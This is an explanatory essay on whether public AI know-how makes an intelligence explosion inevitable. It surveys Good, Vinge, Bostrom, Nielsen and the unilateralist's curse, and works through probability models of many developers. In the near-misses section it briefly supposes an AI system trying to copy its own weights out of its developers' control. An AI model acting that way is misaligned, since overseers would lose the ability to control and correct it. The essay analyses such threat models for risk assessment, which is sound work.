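# Whether public knowledge of how to build AI makes an intelligence explosion inevitable, and how dangerous capabilities spread

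## The question and the terms it uses

An intelligence explosion is a self-reinforcing acceleration of AI progress that begins when AI systems do the research that improves AI. Better systems do research that produces still better systems, and advances that would have taken human researchers years might arrive in months. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965, and for most of the time since then it was speculation. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include people from the leading AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, now urge governments to prepare for one. But they judge that automation has not yet sped up AI research enough to trigger it.

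Some people go further and argue that an explosion is inevitable because the know-how for building AI is public. Know-how here means everything a developer must know to build a system, including published ideas and code, trade secrets, and unwritten skill. On this view, the cost of using the know-how keeps falling until a less careful developer sets off an explosion, whatever the leading developers do. A less careful developer is one who would build or run a dangerous system with fewer precautions than the leaders take. Whether the view is right depends on how people build AI and, more than one might expect, on what "inevitable" means.

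### Good's idea and its condition

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, and claimed that human survival depends on building one early. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that writers who quote the passage often leave out.

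An intelligence explosion depends on machines being able to design better machines. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that Good left part of this condition unstated, namely that the design step has to repeat. One system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than the last at AI research. A single round follows fairly directly from Good's definition, since people designed the first machine and it designs better than people do. The definition doesn't determine how large the gain is, or whether there is still a gain in the tenth round.

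Ord uses the common term "recursive self-improvement" broadly for the repeated process. It covers cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where AI does all of it, including those where the gains soon fizzle out. So recursive self-improvement can be under way without an intelligence explosion, and a company's announcement that it has begun doesn't mean an explosion will follow.

Good (1962) described the idea more concretely in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He imagined engineers who first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, and then, for a little more money, a baby Newton. They educate it, teach it how it is built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good expected "explosive" progress in science at that point, and explained in a note that he meant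 progress far faster than any science had ever seen. He was already concerned about how many people could build such a machine. He thought there should, sooner or later, be only one, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

Chan and colleagues set a similar standard for speed, requiring that AI compress years of advances into months or less. This standard concerns progress in AI itself, which is different from economic growth. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrates the difference with a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which software copies of human brains do skilled work and the world economy doubles every few months. The model describes an economic boom but not an intelligence explosion, because nothing in it is smarter than an existing human.

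### Three feedback loops

Good did not say which part of a machine other machines would improve. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, each with its own delays.

In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, training data and other techniques used to build AI. The central case is a company whose AI systems do all the work of its researchers and engineers. The main delay is training a new model, which Davidson and colleagues estimate takes about three months. Developers can make some improvements to an existing model much faster.

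In the chip technology loop, AI improves the quality of chips. AI would take over the research and design work at firms such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines TSMC uses. Factories would then need many months to adopt the new technology and produce a stock of new chips.

In the chip production loop, robots would increase the number of chips by mining the raw materials and building and running the factories. The extra chips would be used to train better AI, which would design better robots. A new chip factory takes years to build.

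Davidson and colleagues expect AI to close the feedback loop in software first, then in chip research, and then in chip production. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies have direct access to their own workflows and can generate the data they need to automate them. Chip research is harder to automate, partly because specialists outside the AI companies pass on their knowledge from master to apprentice, which leaves little data to train a model on. Chip production also needs advanced robots, and robotics has advanced slowly.

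If the software loop is strong enough by itself, better algorithms alone drive a software intelligence explosion, while the stock of chips and human researchers stays fixed. If the loop also needs better chip designs, Davidson and colleagues call the result an AI-technology explosion, and if it needs more factories too, a full-stack explosion. A single company could run a software explosion if it had enough existing chips and good enough algorithms. A full-stack explosion would involve mines, power plants and factories across many countries, so a lone developer could hardly carry it out unnoticed. The software explosion therefore matters most for a question about less careful developers.

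### What goes into an AI system

A developer needs four things. **Compute** is the computing work used to train systems, test ideas or run finished models. Engineers often count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. **Algorithms** are the structure of the model and the procedure for training it. **Data** are the examples the model learns from, such as text, images, computer code and, increasingly, material that other programs have generated. **Skilled labour** is the researchers and engineers who choose the algorithms and get them to work, and the people who clean and label the data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of assembling the resources for a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars.

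These inputs spread in different ways. Anyone can read a published algorithm, but skill moves with the people who have it, and chips belong to whoever bought them. The inputs can also partly substitute for one another. For example, a developer with better algorithms needs less compute to reach the same performance.

Today's leading systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. During training, the network produces an output from an example, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Pre-training repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses, which takes less compute but a good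 deal of human work.

Inference means running a model after it has been trained, when it answers questions using the weights it already has. Until recently, most gains came from larger training runs. Newer "reasoning systems" also use more compute during inference, because they work through intermediate steps before they answer. Anyone who wants AI systems to do research therefore needs chips both to train the model and to run enough copies of it.

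### Weights and open-weight release

What training leaves behind is, physically, a file of numbers. Whoever holds the file and has enough chips can run the model without repeating the training, and without knowing how the developer did it. A capability can therefore spread by two quite different routes. Followers can learn to build a comparable model, or they can get hold of one that somebody else has built. (Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, falls somewhere between.)

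Many companies keep their models' weights on their own computers and let customers send questions over the internet. These companies can watch how people use the model, refuse certain requests and withdraw the service. An open-weight model, by contrast, has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. People often call these models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that most such releases leave out the training data and the training process. These releases therefore don't fully show how to build the model.

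Tse and colleagues describe open-weight release as one-directional. A company can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it can't withdraw them afterward because it can't collect the copies. It also can't see what people do with those copies, and a user can remove the safeguards and pass the altered version on. Open release also has benefits. Outsiders can check the developer's claims, researchers can study the model's inner workings, and a hospital, for example, can keep its data on its own premises. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open models still need substantial compute and expertise to run and modify, so the risk of misuse at the frontier lies mostly with well-resourced actors.

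### Three questions inside one word

A person who calls an intelligence explosion inevitable is claiming that someone will try to bring one about, that they will be able to build what it requires, and that an explosion will follow if they build it.

There is little doubt that, in general, someone will try to build AI that improves itself. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) names a company, Recursive, which says on its website that it is working on "safe, self-improving superintelligence", and lists others in the same field, including Ricursive Intelligence, Mirendil and Discovery Loop. Chan and colleagues say that the leading AI companies also aim to automate their own research. But these firms work in the open, and most are under some pressure to take care. Their efforts don't show whether anyone would still try after the leaders had stopped or governments had banned it.

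The ability to build AI depends on inputs. A developer may want to build it and have the published papers but still lack the chips, data or people. This ability also depends on other actors, since somebody has to sell the chips and supply the power.

If a developer builds systems that do AI research as well as people can, an intelligence explosion still might not follow. Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes. In a "fizzle", each improvement makes the next so much harder to find that progress dies away. In a "combustion", AI gradually raises the growth rate as one more contributor to a large economy. In the third, an explosion, a system uses its gains to make further gains so quickly and effectively that its abilities rise sharply. Yudkowsky argues for the third, but treats the three as points on a spectrum and notes that many people have questioned Good's word "unquestionably". Chan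 and colleagues say an explosion "could" happen and call the evidence preliminary.

An explosion can be less likely than not even when each step toward it is at least as likely as not. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 95% chance that someone tries, an 80% chance that someone who tries succeeds, and a 50% chance that an explosion follows success. The chance of all three is then 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 38%. The spread of know-how can increase the number of people who try, and it makes success easier for each of them. It has much less effect on whether automated research speeds itself up enough to cause an explosion, which depends mainly on how hard further improvements are to find.

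### Certain, soon, or the default

"Inevitable" is also ambiguous about time and about human choice. It can mean that something is certain to happen eventually, even if that is very far off. An event with a one in a hundred chance of happening each year is almost certain to happen within five centuries, but has less than a one in ten chance of happening in the next decade. A government deciding what to do this year needs to know whether "inevitable" means eventually or soon.

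Good was sure that an explosion would follow once machines could design better machines, but he was less sure that they ever would. In 1962 he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, which would leave people with devices "merely fantastically useful" for finding information, though he thought this unlikely. His guess for the date was 1978. The date was wrong, but that is almost no evidence about whether an explosion would follow if machines could design better ones.

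People also call an outcome inevitable when they mean that it will happen by default, unless somebody acts. Davidson and colleagues estimate a roughly 50% chance that progress would keep accelerating once AI had fully automated software research, and a roughly 90% chance if it had also automated chip design and production. They exclude regulation and conflict from these estimates, and say that including them would lower the likelihood. The figures therefore describe where the technology would tend to go if people left it alone. Such a forecast can be correct even if the event never happens, because people may take it seriously and step in.

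Yudkowsky describes a case from nuclear physics, but cautions that he is not arguing by analogy. In Chicago in December 1942, Enrico Fermi had a control rod drawn another twelve inches out of the first nuclear reactor and announced that the reaction would now climb without levelling off. It doubled every two minutes until the operators shut it down after twenty-eight minutes. Fermi was right about the default outcome, but the operators could prevent it because there was only one reactor and they controlled it. If many developers can each build a dangerous system, preventing the default outcome means restraining every one of them, including any that nobody has noticed.

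## The argument that a careless developer will eventually appear

Some writers think that nobody can restrain every AI developer, because the number of people able to build a dangerous system will keep growing and sooner or later one of them will be careless. They rarely set the argument out in full. Assembled from their various statements, it goes like this:

1. The know-how for building AI becomes public, and it stays public.
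2. The resources that a developer needs in order to use the know-how keep falling.
3. Developers differ in how much care they take.
4. No authority can stop all of them.
5. Therefore, a careless developer eventually builds a system that sets off an intelligence explosion.

As know-how becomes public and costs fall, more people can build the system. Developers differ in how careful they are, so a larger group is more likely to include someone careless, and that person goes ahead if no authority can stop everyone. A developer might be careless without ill will, because they doubt that the danger is real or are in a hurry.

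The argument also assumes that such a system is possible, that its cost will fall far enough for a careless developer to afford it, and that nothing else will change the situation before then.

### Competition, bans and published knowledge

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge made an early version of this argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He used "the Singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence begins to drive progress, and he argued that if it can happen, it will. Progress toward it would continue even if every government in the world understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". Every advance in automation, he reasoned, brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that laws against such advances only ensure that "someone else will get them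 first".

Even a cautious government would go ahead if it expected a rival to, so this reasoning doesn't depend on falling costs or careless developers. But Vinge thought competition would work against caution, because rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it clearly less able than a machine without them. He therefore expected competitors to favour the more dangerous kind.

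Vinge's claim about bans is stronger than his evidence, since the only bans he mentions in that passage are fictional. He also meant his "if" as a real condition. He allowed that a single neuron might do far more computing than most people believed, so the computers of the time could be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Hardware progress might then level off before any machine "woke up", and the Singularity would never come. He didn't think this likely, and said he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030.

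The computer scientist Bill Joy was more worried about individuals and small groups. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), he warned of "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Nuclear weapons required rare materials and large facilities, but Joy feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would require little more than knowledge, which is much harder to restrict.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a more general principle, the technological completion conjecture. Under this conjecture, people will obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. The conjecture doesn't cover when people will obtain a capability or who will obtain it first. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argues that completely stopping technological development would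 require something close to an end to invention everywhere, which would itself be a catastrophe. He adds that even if people were bound to develop every technology eventually, the order and timing would still matter, because protective technologies might arrive before the dangerous ones.

The scientist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives a good reason to doubt the simpler claim that people will discover everything they could discover. Because the number of possible arrangements of matter and information is exponentially large, he concludes that most technologies will never be found, however much intelligence or computing power goes into the search. This doesn't refute Bostrom's conjecture, which is about important basic capabilities and not about every device that could provide them. People might miss nearly all the ways to build a superhuman AI and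 still find one. But to show that a capability is inevitable, one has to show that a search is likely to reach it, not just that it is possible.

Yudkowsky applied the argument to AI in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. He writes that people can't just decide not to build AGI, because GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. Two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, he writes, five other actors will be able to do so. Over time, he says, increasingly weak actors with smaller shares of the world's computing power can build AGI too.

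He also rejects the idea of building only a weak, safe system. He remarks that a sponge is very safe, but building one doesn't stop somebody else from building something dangerous. He argues that more developers will later be able to build a stronger system, and one of them will. He concludes that agreements among the powerful actors only delay this, and that whoever builds the stronger system first has to use it to stop the rest.

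Yudkowsky gives no derivation for the figure of five actors in two years. Elsewhere in the list, the next developer arrives after six months, a year or three years. He probably uses these numbers to say that the gap will be short. His version also relies less on carelessness than the numbered argument does. He thinks that developers have to get a dangerous system right on the first try, and that even a careful developer would probably fail with current techniques.

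### If nuclear weapons had been easy to make

The best-known illustration of the argument is Bostrom's question about what would have happened if an atomic bomb had required only some glass, a metal object and a battery. In September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce.

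Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret. But to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret further. Few would have listened without an explanation. Suppose he had won over Einstein, and they had persuaded President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. The government could hardly have explained the ban in public. Physicists who had lost their jobs would have wondered what the secret was, and some would have worked it out. One might have told colleagues to impress them, and another might have published it to protest the ban. Spies and disgruntled employees would also have leaked it. Even without a leak, scientists in other countries would have made the same discovery independently, and as physics advanced, an inventive student could soon have made it too.

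Warnings about the dangers of AI have a similar problem. According to Nielsen, early ones seem to have inspired several people to start what are now the leading AI companies.

Banning the materials would also have failed in Bostrom's story. After losing a few cities, governments might have tried to confiscate window panes and batteries, but broken glass would have lain around for a long time, some people would have hidden their batteries, and civilization needs metal. In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, governments would have enforced the ban with constant surveillance, police raids on homes and executions on the spot. In his pessimistic one, law and order would have collapsed, and factions would have fought nuclear civil wars until nobody was left who could assemble a bomb. Even then, survivors would have passed on the knowledge, or physicists would have rediscovered it later.

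Real nuclear weapons turned out differently mainly because the material is so hard to make. More than seventy years after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Bostrom counted only nine states with nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group or other non-state actor is known to have had one. He partly credits treaties and other efforts against proliferation. This history also counts against Vinge's view of bans, because most states have gone without nuclear weapons despite the enormous military advantage they offer.

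Nielsen gives figures that show how narrow the barrier to building a nuclear weapon was. The energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices, whereas the Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. He also cites Ted Taylor, an eminent American weapons designer, who thought one crude bomb design was so simple that he refused to describe it. But a would-be bomb maker still needs plutonium, and nobody knows an easy way to make it.

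The comparison supports the careless-developer argument only if the inputs to AI are more like glass and batteries than like plutonium. Published algorithms resemble Szilard's secret because nobody can take them back. Chips, however, are physical objects that a few companies make. When Yudkowsky says they are everywhere, he assumes that nobody could control them.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

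Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball.

Bostrom also gives a more exact version. If technological development continues, people will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in global GDP that lasts longer than a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

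- **Limited capacity for preventive policing.** States can't monitor and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99% of the population strongly opposes the act.
- **Limited capacity for global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, particularly when vital national security interests are at stake.
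- **Diverse motivations.** Many actors pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

The premise that no authority can stop everyone amounts to assuming that policing and global governance are both weak. Assuming an apocalyptic residual goes further than assuming that developers differ in care, because the members of this group want the destruction.

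Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He also doesn't think it implies doom, since its definition allows that a civilization could survive a black ball if it improved its policing and governance enough. A period of vulnerability can also end when someone invents affordable protection.

The danger in Bostrom's easy-nukes story comes from people who want to destroy cities, but another of his examples is closer to the case of a careless AI developer. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, Manhattan Project scientists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it could not. But experts can make large errors in this kind of calculation. In 1954, American scientists expected a bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons and got 15, because they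 had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing.

Bostrom then imagines that the earlier calculation had shown a 1% chance of ending all life on Earth, and that settling the question would have taken another ten years of study. The project's leaders would presumably have preferred to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Rivalry gives them a reason to run a risk they would all rather avoid, though nobody in the example is malicious and the leaders need not be reckless.

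Bostrom comes closest to the careless-developer argument when he says that, if a technology carries a hidden danger, a careful first actor helps only if no "onrush of incautious actors" follows before the world has become safer in some other way.

How easy a technology has to be before it threatens civilization depends on how much harm a single use can do. Suppose five semi-skilled people would need a year to build one small nuclear bomb. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive in such a world. If the same effort could produce a pathogen able to kill billions from a single release, he thinks civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years. An uncontrolled intelligence explosion would resemble the pathogen, because one might be enough. Even if nobody could build the system at home, a few dozen capable companies and states could therefore suffice if one of them were careless enough.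 The argument also assumes that an intelligence explosion would go badly, since the vulnerable world hypothesis is about devastation.

### How easy ruin could be

Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously but also explains why it is so hard to assess. He asks whether "recipes for ruin" exist, meaning simple, easily executed and nearly ungovernable ways to cause immense destruction. He calls the opposing view the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that people are extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as weak as they are now. Nielsen says he implicitly believed this for most of his life and that many technology enthusiasts treat it as obvious.

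One argument that we live in a friendly world is that if ruin were easy, it would already have happened by accident. Nielsen replies that random events explore only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, even over billions of years, while a person who understands the subject can search where the dangerous ones are likely to be.

He illustrates this with an imaginary planet. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, which puts out fires, and its sands are grains of magnesium with a thin, inert coating. The inhabitants have never seen a fire and would find the idea of a planet-wide one absurd. But once they understood the chemistry, they could start one with a little oxygen and an intense spark. The burning magnesium would break down the carbon dioxide and release more oxygen, sustaining the fire. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations. The example shows that such a recipe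 could exist for a long time without people suspecting it, but not that one exists on Earth.

The harder objection is that nobody can test the vulnerable world hypothesis in the usual way. If somebody invented a cheap technology that wiped out humanity, that would refute the Friendly World Hypothesis, but too late to help. Even then, it wouldn't show that the outcome had been nearly inevitable. Nielsen still thinks that knowledge of fire, pandemics, nuclear weapons and the like can make the hypothesis more or less plausible. This seems right, but it leaves much to judgment, which he notes depends heavily on a person's own field. Admiral William Leahy, for example, who had taught physics and chemistry, said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off.

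Nielsen also observes that a technology's destructive power depends on its surroundings. For example, fire is much less dangerous where people have fire-resistant materials and a fire service. Similarly, what happens when a careless developer builds a powerful AI system depends partly on the defences other people have by then. The numbered premises don't account for those defences.

### Whether the careless can change

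In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković describes his proposals as additions to Bostrom's framework, not criticisms of it. They still raise two problems for anyone who uses the framework to argue that disaster is unavoidable.

One problem is that the phrase "if technological development continues" is ambiguous. Development could continue blindly, like drawing balls from an urn, or people could direct it. Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies and the links between them, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, so that researchers could identify the catastrophic ones (the "black balls") and avoid developing them. His reply to people who think this is too complex is that engineers have often achieved what experts had declared impossible, though he admits that this doesn't show the mapping problem is solvable.

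A map would be most useful against dangers that nobody has thought of, but Good described an intelligence explosion in the 1960s. Knowing which lines of research lead to one might still help, but as Bostrom says of risk assessment in general, the knowledge reduces the risk only if it leads someone to take other measures.

Ćirković also argues that experiences turn people into members of the apocalyptic residual, so it is not a fixed set of people. He thinks totalitarianism is an important cause. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. If Ćirković is right, mass surveillance could backfire by radicalizing more people. He supports the idea with the novel and with scholarship on totalitarian ideology, but has not measured how large the effect is.

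Bostrom argues that shrinking the residual of destructive people might not reduce the risk much. For some technologies, one such person would be enough, so reducing their number would help only if it reached zero. More generally, he suggests that halving the residual might cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because the number of people needed to devastate civilization is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Ćirković responds that destruction probably requires some minimum number of people working together, so a smaller residual would at least delay it.

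This exchange looks different when the worry is careless developers. Prison doesn't deter someone who is willing to die, but a developer who wants profit, prestige or a lead over a rival will respond to fines, legal liability and nervous investors. Making such people more careful should be easier than talking members of the apocalyptic residual out of wanting destruction. But careless people surely far outnumber people who want to destroy civilization, and if Vinge is right about competition, the developers who skip precautions will often be the ones who get ahead.

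### Which premises are conceptual and which are empirical

The premise that developers differ in care comes closest to being true by definition. In any group whose members differ in care, someone is the least careful. If more developers join, the lowest level of care either stays the same or falls. This follows from the meaning of "least" and would be true of any technology.

Whether the least careful AI developer is careless enough to cause a disaster is an empirical question. Bostrom writes that in a world where nuclear weapons are easy to make, destruction "almost follows from the law of large numbers". His conclusion also depends on the assumption that a person picked at random has a small but appreciable chance of wanting to destroy a city. That is plausible for a population of billions, but it is less clear that a similar assumption holds for AI developers, who are far fewer and are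 not a random sample. They need money, skill and the ability to work in large teams, and these requirements could select for either caution or recklessness.

The premise about know-how combines two claims. The first is that people can't un-invent something, which is nearly true by definition, although they can forget how to make it. The second is that the know-how will become public, which is an empirical question because companies can keep secrets and some skills are hard to write down.

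The premise about falling resources is empirical, and it is too weak for the argument because a cost can fall every year forever without reaching a level that a careless developer can afford. If a system costs $100 million and the price drops by $25 million in the first year, then by half the previous year's drop each year after that, the price will always stay above $50 million. For the argument to work, the cost must fall below a particular sum while the other premises still hold.

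Whether any authority could stop all the developers is also an empirical question, but the answer depends partly on what governments and companies decide to do. Someone can accept the other premises and fear an intelligence explosion but still reject this premise. In *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) warns of great risks beyond the threshold but says that crossing it "is not inevitable".

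## How the odds change with the number of developers

The claim that a careless developer will eventually set off an intelligence explosion depends partly on how small risks from each developer add up over many developers and many years. Under some simple assumptions an explosion becomes certain, but under others that are just as simple, the chance levels off well short of certainty, however much time passes.

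### A constant risk

Suppose that each of N developers has the same probability p of setting off an explosion in any given year. Suppose also that the risks are independent, so that one developer's luck has no bearing on another's. A developer gets through a year safely with probability 1 − p. For nothing to happen in T years, all N developers have to get through every year, which makes N × T safe developer-years. The chance of at least one explosion is therefore

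1 − (1 − p)^(NT)

If p is 1% and T is 20 years, the chance is about 18% with one developer, 63% with five and over 99.9% with 50. These figures are only illustrations, because nobody has measured p.

If p stays constant, even a lone developer would eventually cause an explosion, because the formula applies the same risk forever. With more developers, it would happen sooner. Five developers reach even odds of an explosion after about 14 years, and 50 reach them in less than a year and a half.

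### A risk that changes

A more general formula lets both the number of developers and the risk change. The hazard rate h(t) is the probability per unit of time that a developer sets off an explosion, given that nobody has done so yet. N(t) is the number of developers at time t. Multiplying the two gives the combined rate for the whole group, and adding up that rate over time gives the integral in this formula for the chance of at least one explosion:

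1 − exp(−∫N(t)h(t)dt)

The chance is 63% when the integral reaches 1, 86% at 2, and 95% at 3. It approaches 100% only if the integral grows without limit.

Take five developers who each start with a risk of 1% a year, and suppose that better safety techniques halve this risk every five years. The integral then never exceeds about 0.36, so the chance of an explosion is about 30% over all future time. If the number of developers also doubles every five years, the two changes cancel out. The combined rate stays at 5% a year, and an explosion is certain. If the number doubles only every ten years, the chance over all time is about 51%. (These are illustrations too.)

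A risk that falls toward zero can still add up to certainty if it falls slowly enough. Suppose the combined rate starts at 5% a year and falls to half that after five years, a third after ten, a quarter after fifteen, and so on. The integral of this rate grows without limit, so an explosion is eventually certain. But the chance of one in the first century is only about 53%, and it takes roughly 500 million years to reach 99%.

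So anyone who argues that the number of developers makes an intelligence explosion certain has to show that this number, N, will keep growing indefinitely, about as fast as the risk per developer, h, falls. Public know-how and falling costs are reasons to expect N to grow. They are much weaker evidence about h, which rules on testing and security could lower. N also seems unlikely to double forever, because the supply of companies, people and chips is limited. But h might rise for a while, because more capable systems could be more dangerous to run.

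### Shared dangers and uneven care

The risks from different developers are unlikely to be independent. Developers read the same papers and build similar systems, so a method that is dangerous for one is probably dangerous for the others. They also share the uncertainty about whether automated research would speed itself up enough to cause an explosion. Davidson and colleagues put the odds of that at roughly even for software. If software research would not speed itself up enough, careless developers could not cause a software explosion, however many there were.

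Developers also differ in how careful they are. The table shows how much these two complications matter over 20 years. The average risk is 1% per developer per year in every row.

| Assumption | 5 developers | 50 developers |
|---|---|---|
| Every developer has an independent 1% risk | 63% | over 99.9% |
| The risk is equally likely to be 2% for everyone or zero for everyone | 43% | 50% |
| Each developer has a one in ten chance of being careless, with a 10% risk; the rest have none | 37% | 99% |

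When the danger is shared, extra developers can't push the chance above 50%, because half the time there is nothing to set off. The number of developers does make the difference when care is uneven, which is the case that best fits the argument about a careless developer. A small group may then be safe because it happens to include nobody careless. The chance of that is 59% with five developers but only about 0.5% with 50.

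The odds also depend on how careful the new developers are, so their number alone is a poor guide to the risk. With five developers who each have a risk of 1% a year, the chance over 20 years is 63%. Adding 45 very careful developers, each with a risk of 0.01% a year, raises it only to about 67%. Adding a single developer with a risk of 20% a year to the original five raises it to 99.6%.

### Reacting to near misses

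The formula for constant, independent risks also fails to account for people learning. *Safety Cases* (2024), a work on how developers can justify the safety of advanced AI, discusses the same formula as a naive way to estimate the risk from many AI subsystems. One reason the formula misleads is that developers may see failed attempts and respond. For example, if they catch a system competently trying to copy its weights out of their control, they will probably watch all similar systems more closely. In a more extreme case, they would withdraw all their systems until they had shown again that they were safe to use.

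The same reasoning could apply to separate companies. Suppose there are nine visible failures for every intelligence explosion, and everyone stops for good after the first failure. Then the chance that an explosion comes before any failure is one in ten. Adding developers makes both come sooner, so the chance is the same for five developers as for 50.

This example is optimistic, since a failure may go unnoticed and a rival may carry on regardless. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) predicts that even a disaster that fell short of ending humanity wouldn't slow a race to AGI, because the winner would still take everything. That prediction comes from a mathematical model, not from how companies have behaved after accidents.

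### Well-meaning developers who disagree

A group can also do harm without any member being reckless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone but disagree about whether some action would do more good than harm. If any member can act alone, the most optimistic one in effect decides for everybody, which they call the unilateralist's curse. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who thought that a few rabbits "could do little harm".

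In the model, an action has a true value V*, which nobody knows. Each person's estimate equals V* plus a random error, and a person acts if their estimate is above zero. Suppose the action is harmful, with V* = −1, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then acts by mistake only if their error exceeds +1, which has a probability of about 16%. The chance that at least one person acts is 29% for two people, 58% for five and 97% for 20. Bostrom and colleagues' formula gives 49.9% for four people, although they write that four is enough to pass 50%.

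The result depends heavily on how obvious the harm is. If V* is −3, each person has about a 0.13% chance of making the mistake, and the chance that at least one person in a group of 50 makes it is only 6.5%. So the number of developers matters most when a system is dangerous but informed people can still disagree about it. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, proves that the chance approaches 100% as the group grows, unless people's errors are limited in size and the action is so bad that even the largest possible error wouldn't make it look good. It also notes that in real cases people's information probably isn't independent.

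The curse applies to publishing know-how as well as to using it. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had kept it secret. Staff at the *Progressive* magazine, who thought secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, pieced the mechanism together and published it.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the LessWrong forum, shows that the unilateralist's curse is weaker if people take it into account. Your decision to act matters only if nobody else acts. But in that case the others have probably concluded that acting is a bad idea, which is a reason to doubt your own judgment. Fully rational people would therefore act on a favourable impression only some of the time.

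Suppose there are 15 such people, each action is as likely to be good as bad, and each person's impression is right 75% of the time. They would act on a favourable impression about 15% of the time. If the action is harmful, the chance that somebody takes it is then about 43%, compared with 99% if everyone follows their own impression. That chance levels off at about 42% as the group grows, instead of approaching 100%. But this caution also means that if the action is good, there's an 18% chance that none of the 15 people takes it.

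Bostrom and colleagues discuss this kind of adjustment but doubt that people can usually manage it. They also suggest that people pool their information, defer to existing laws and institutions, or hold a majority vote. In 1974, for example, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they had settled the safety questions together, and the moratorium held until their conference at Asilomar the next year. But these remedies bind only those who accept them. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a case in which five nations vote on a project to cool the planet, and one of the five intends to go ahead whatever the result.

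Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks society often manages the problem well. Most cities could probably afford to release particles that cool the planet, yet he finds it very unlikely that one would do so over the objections of the rest of the world. Similarly, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on even if it may have side effects, because later testing exists to catch them. Armstrong makes exceptions for rare but extreme disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies. He thought future AI, though not the AI of 2016, would fall under all three exceptions.

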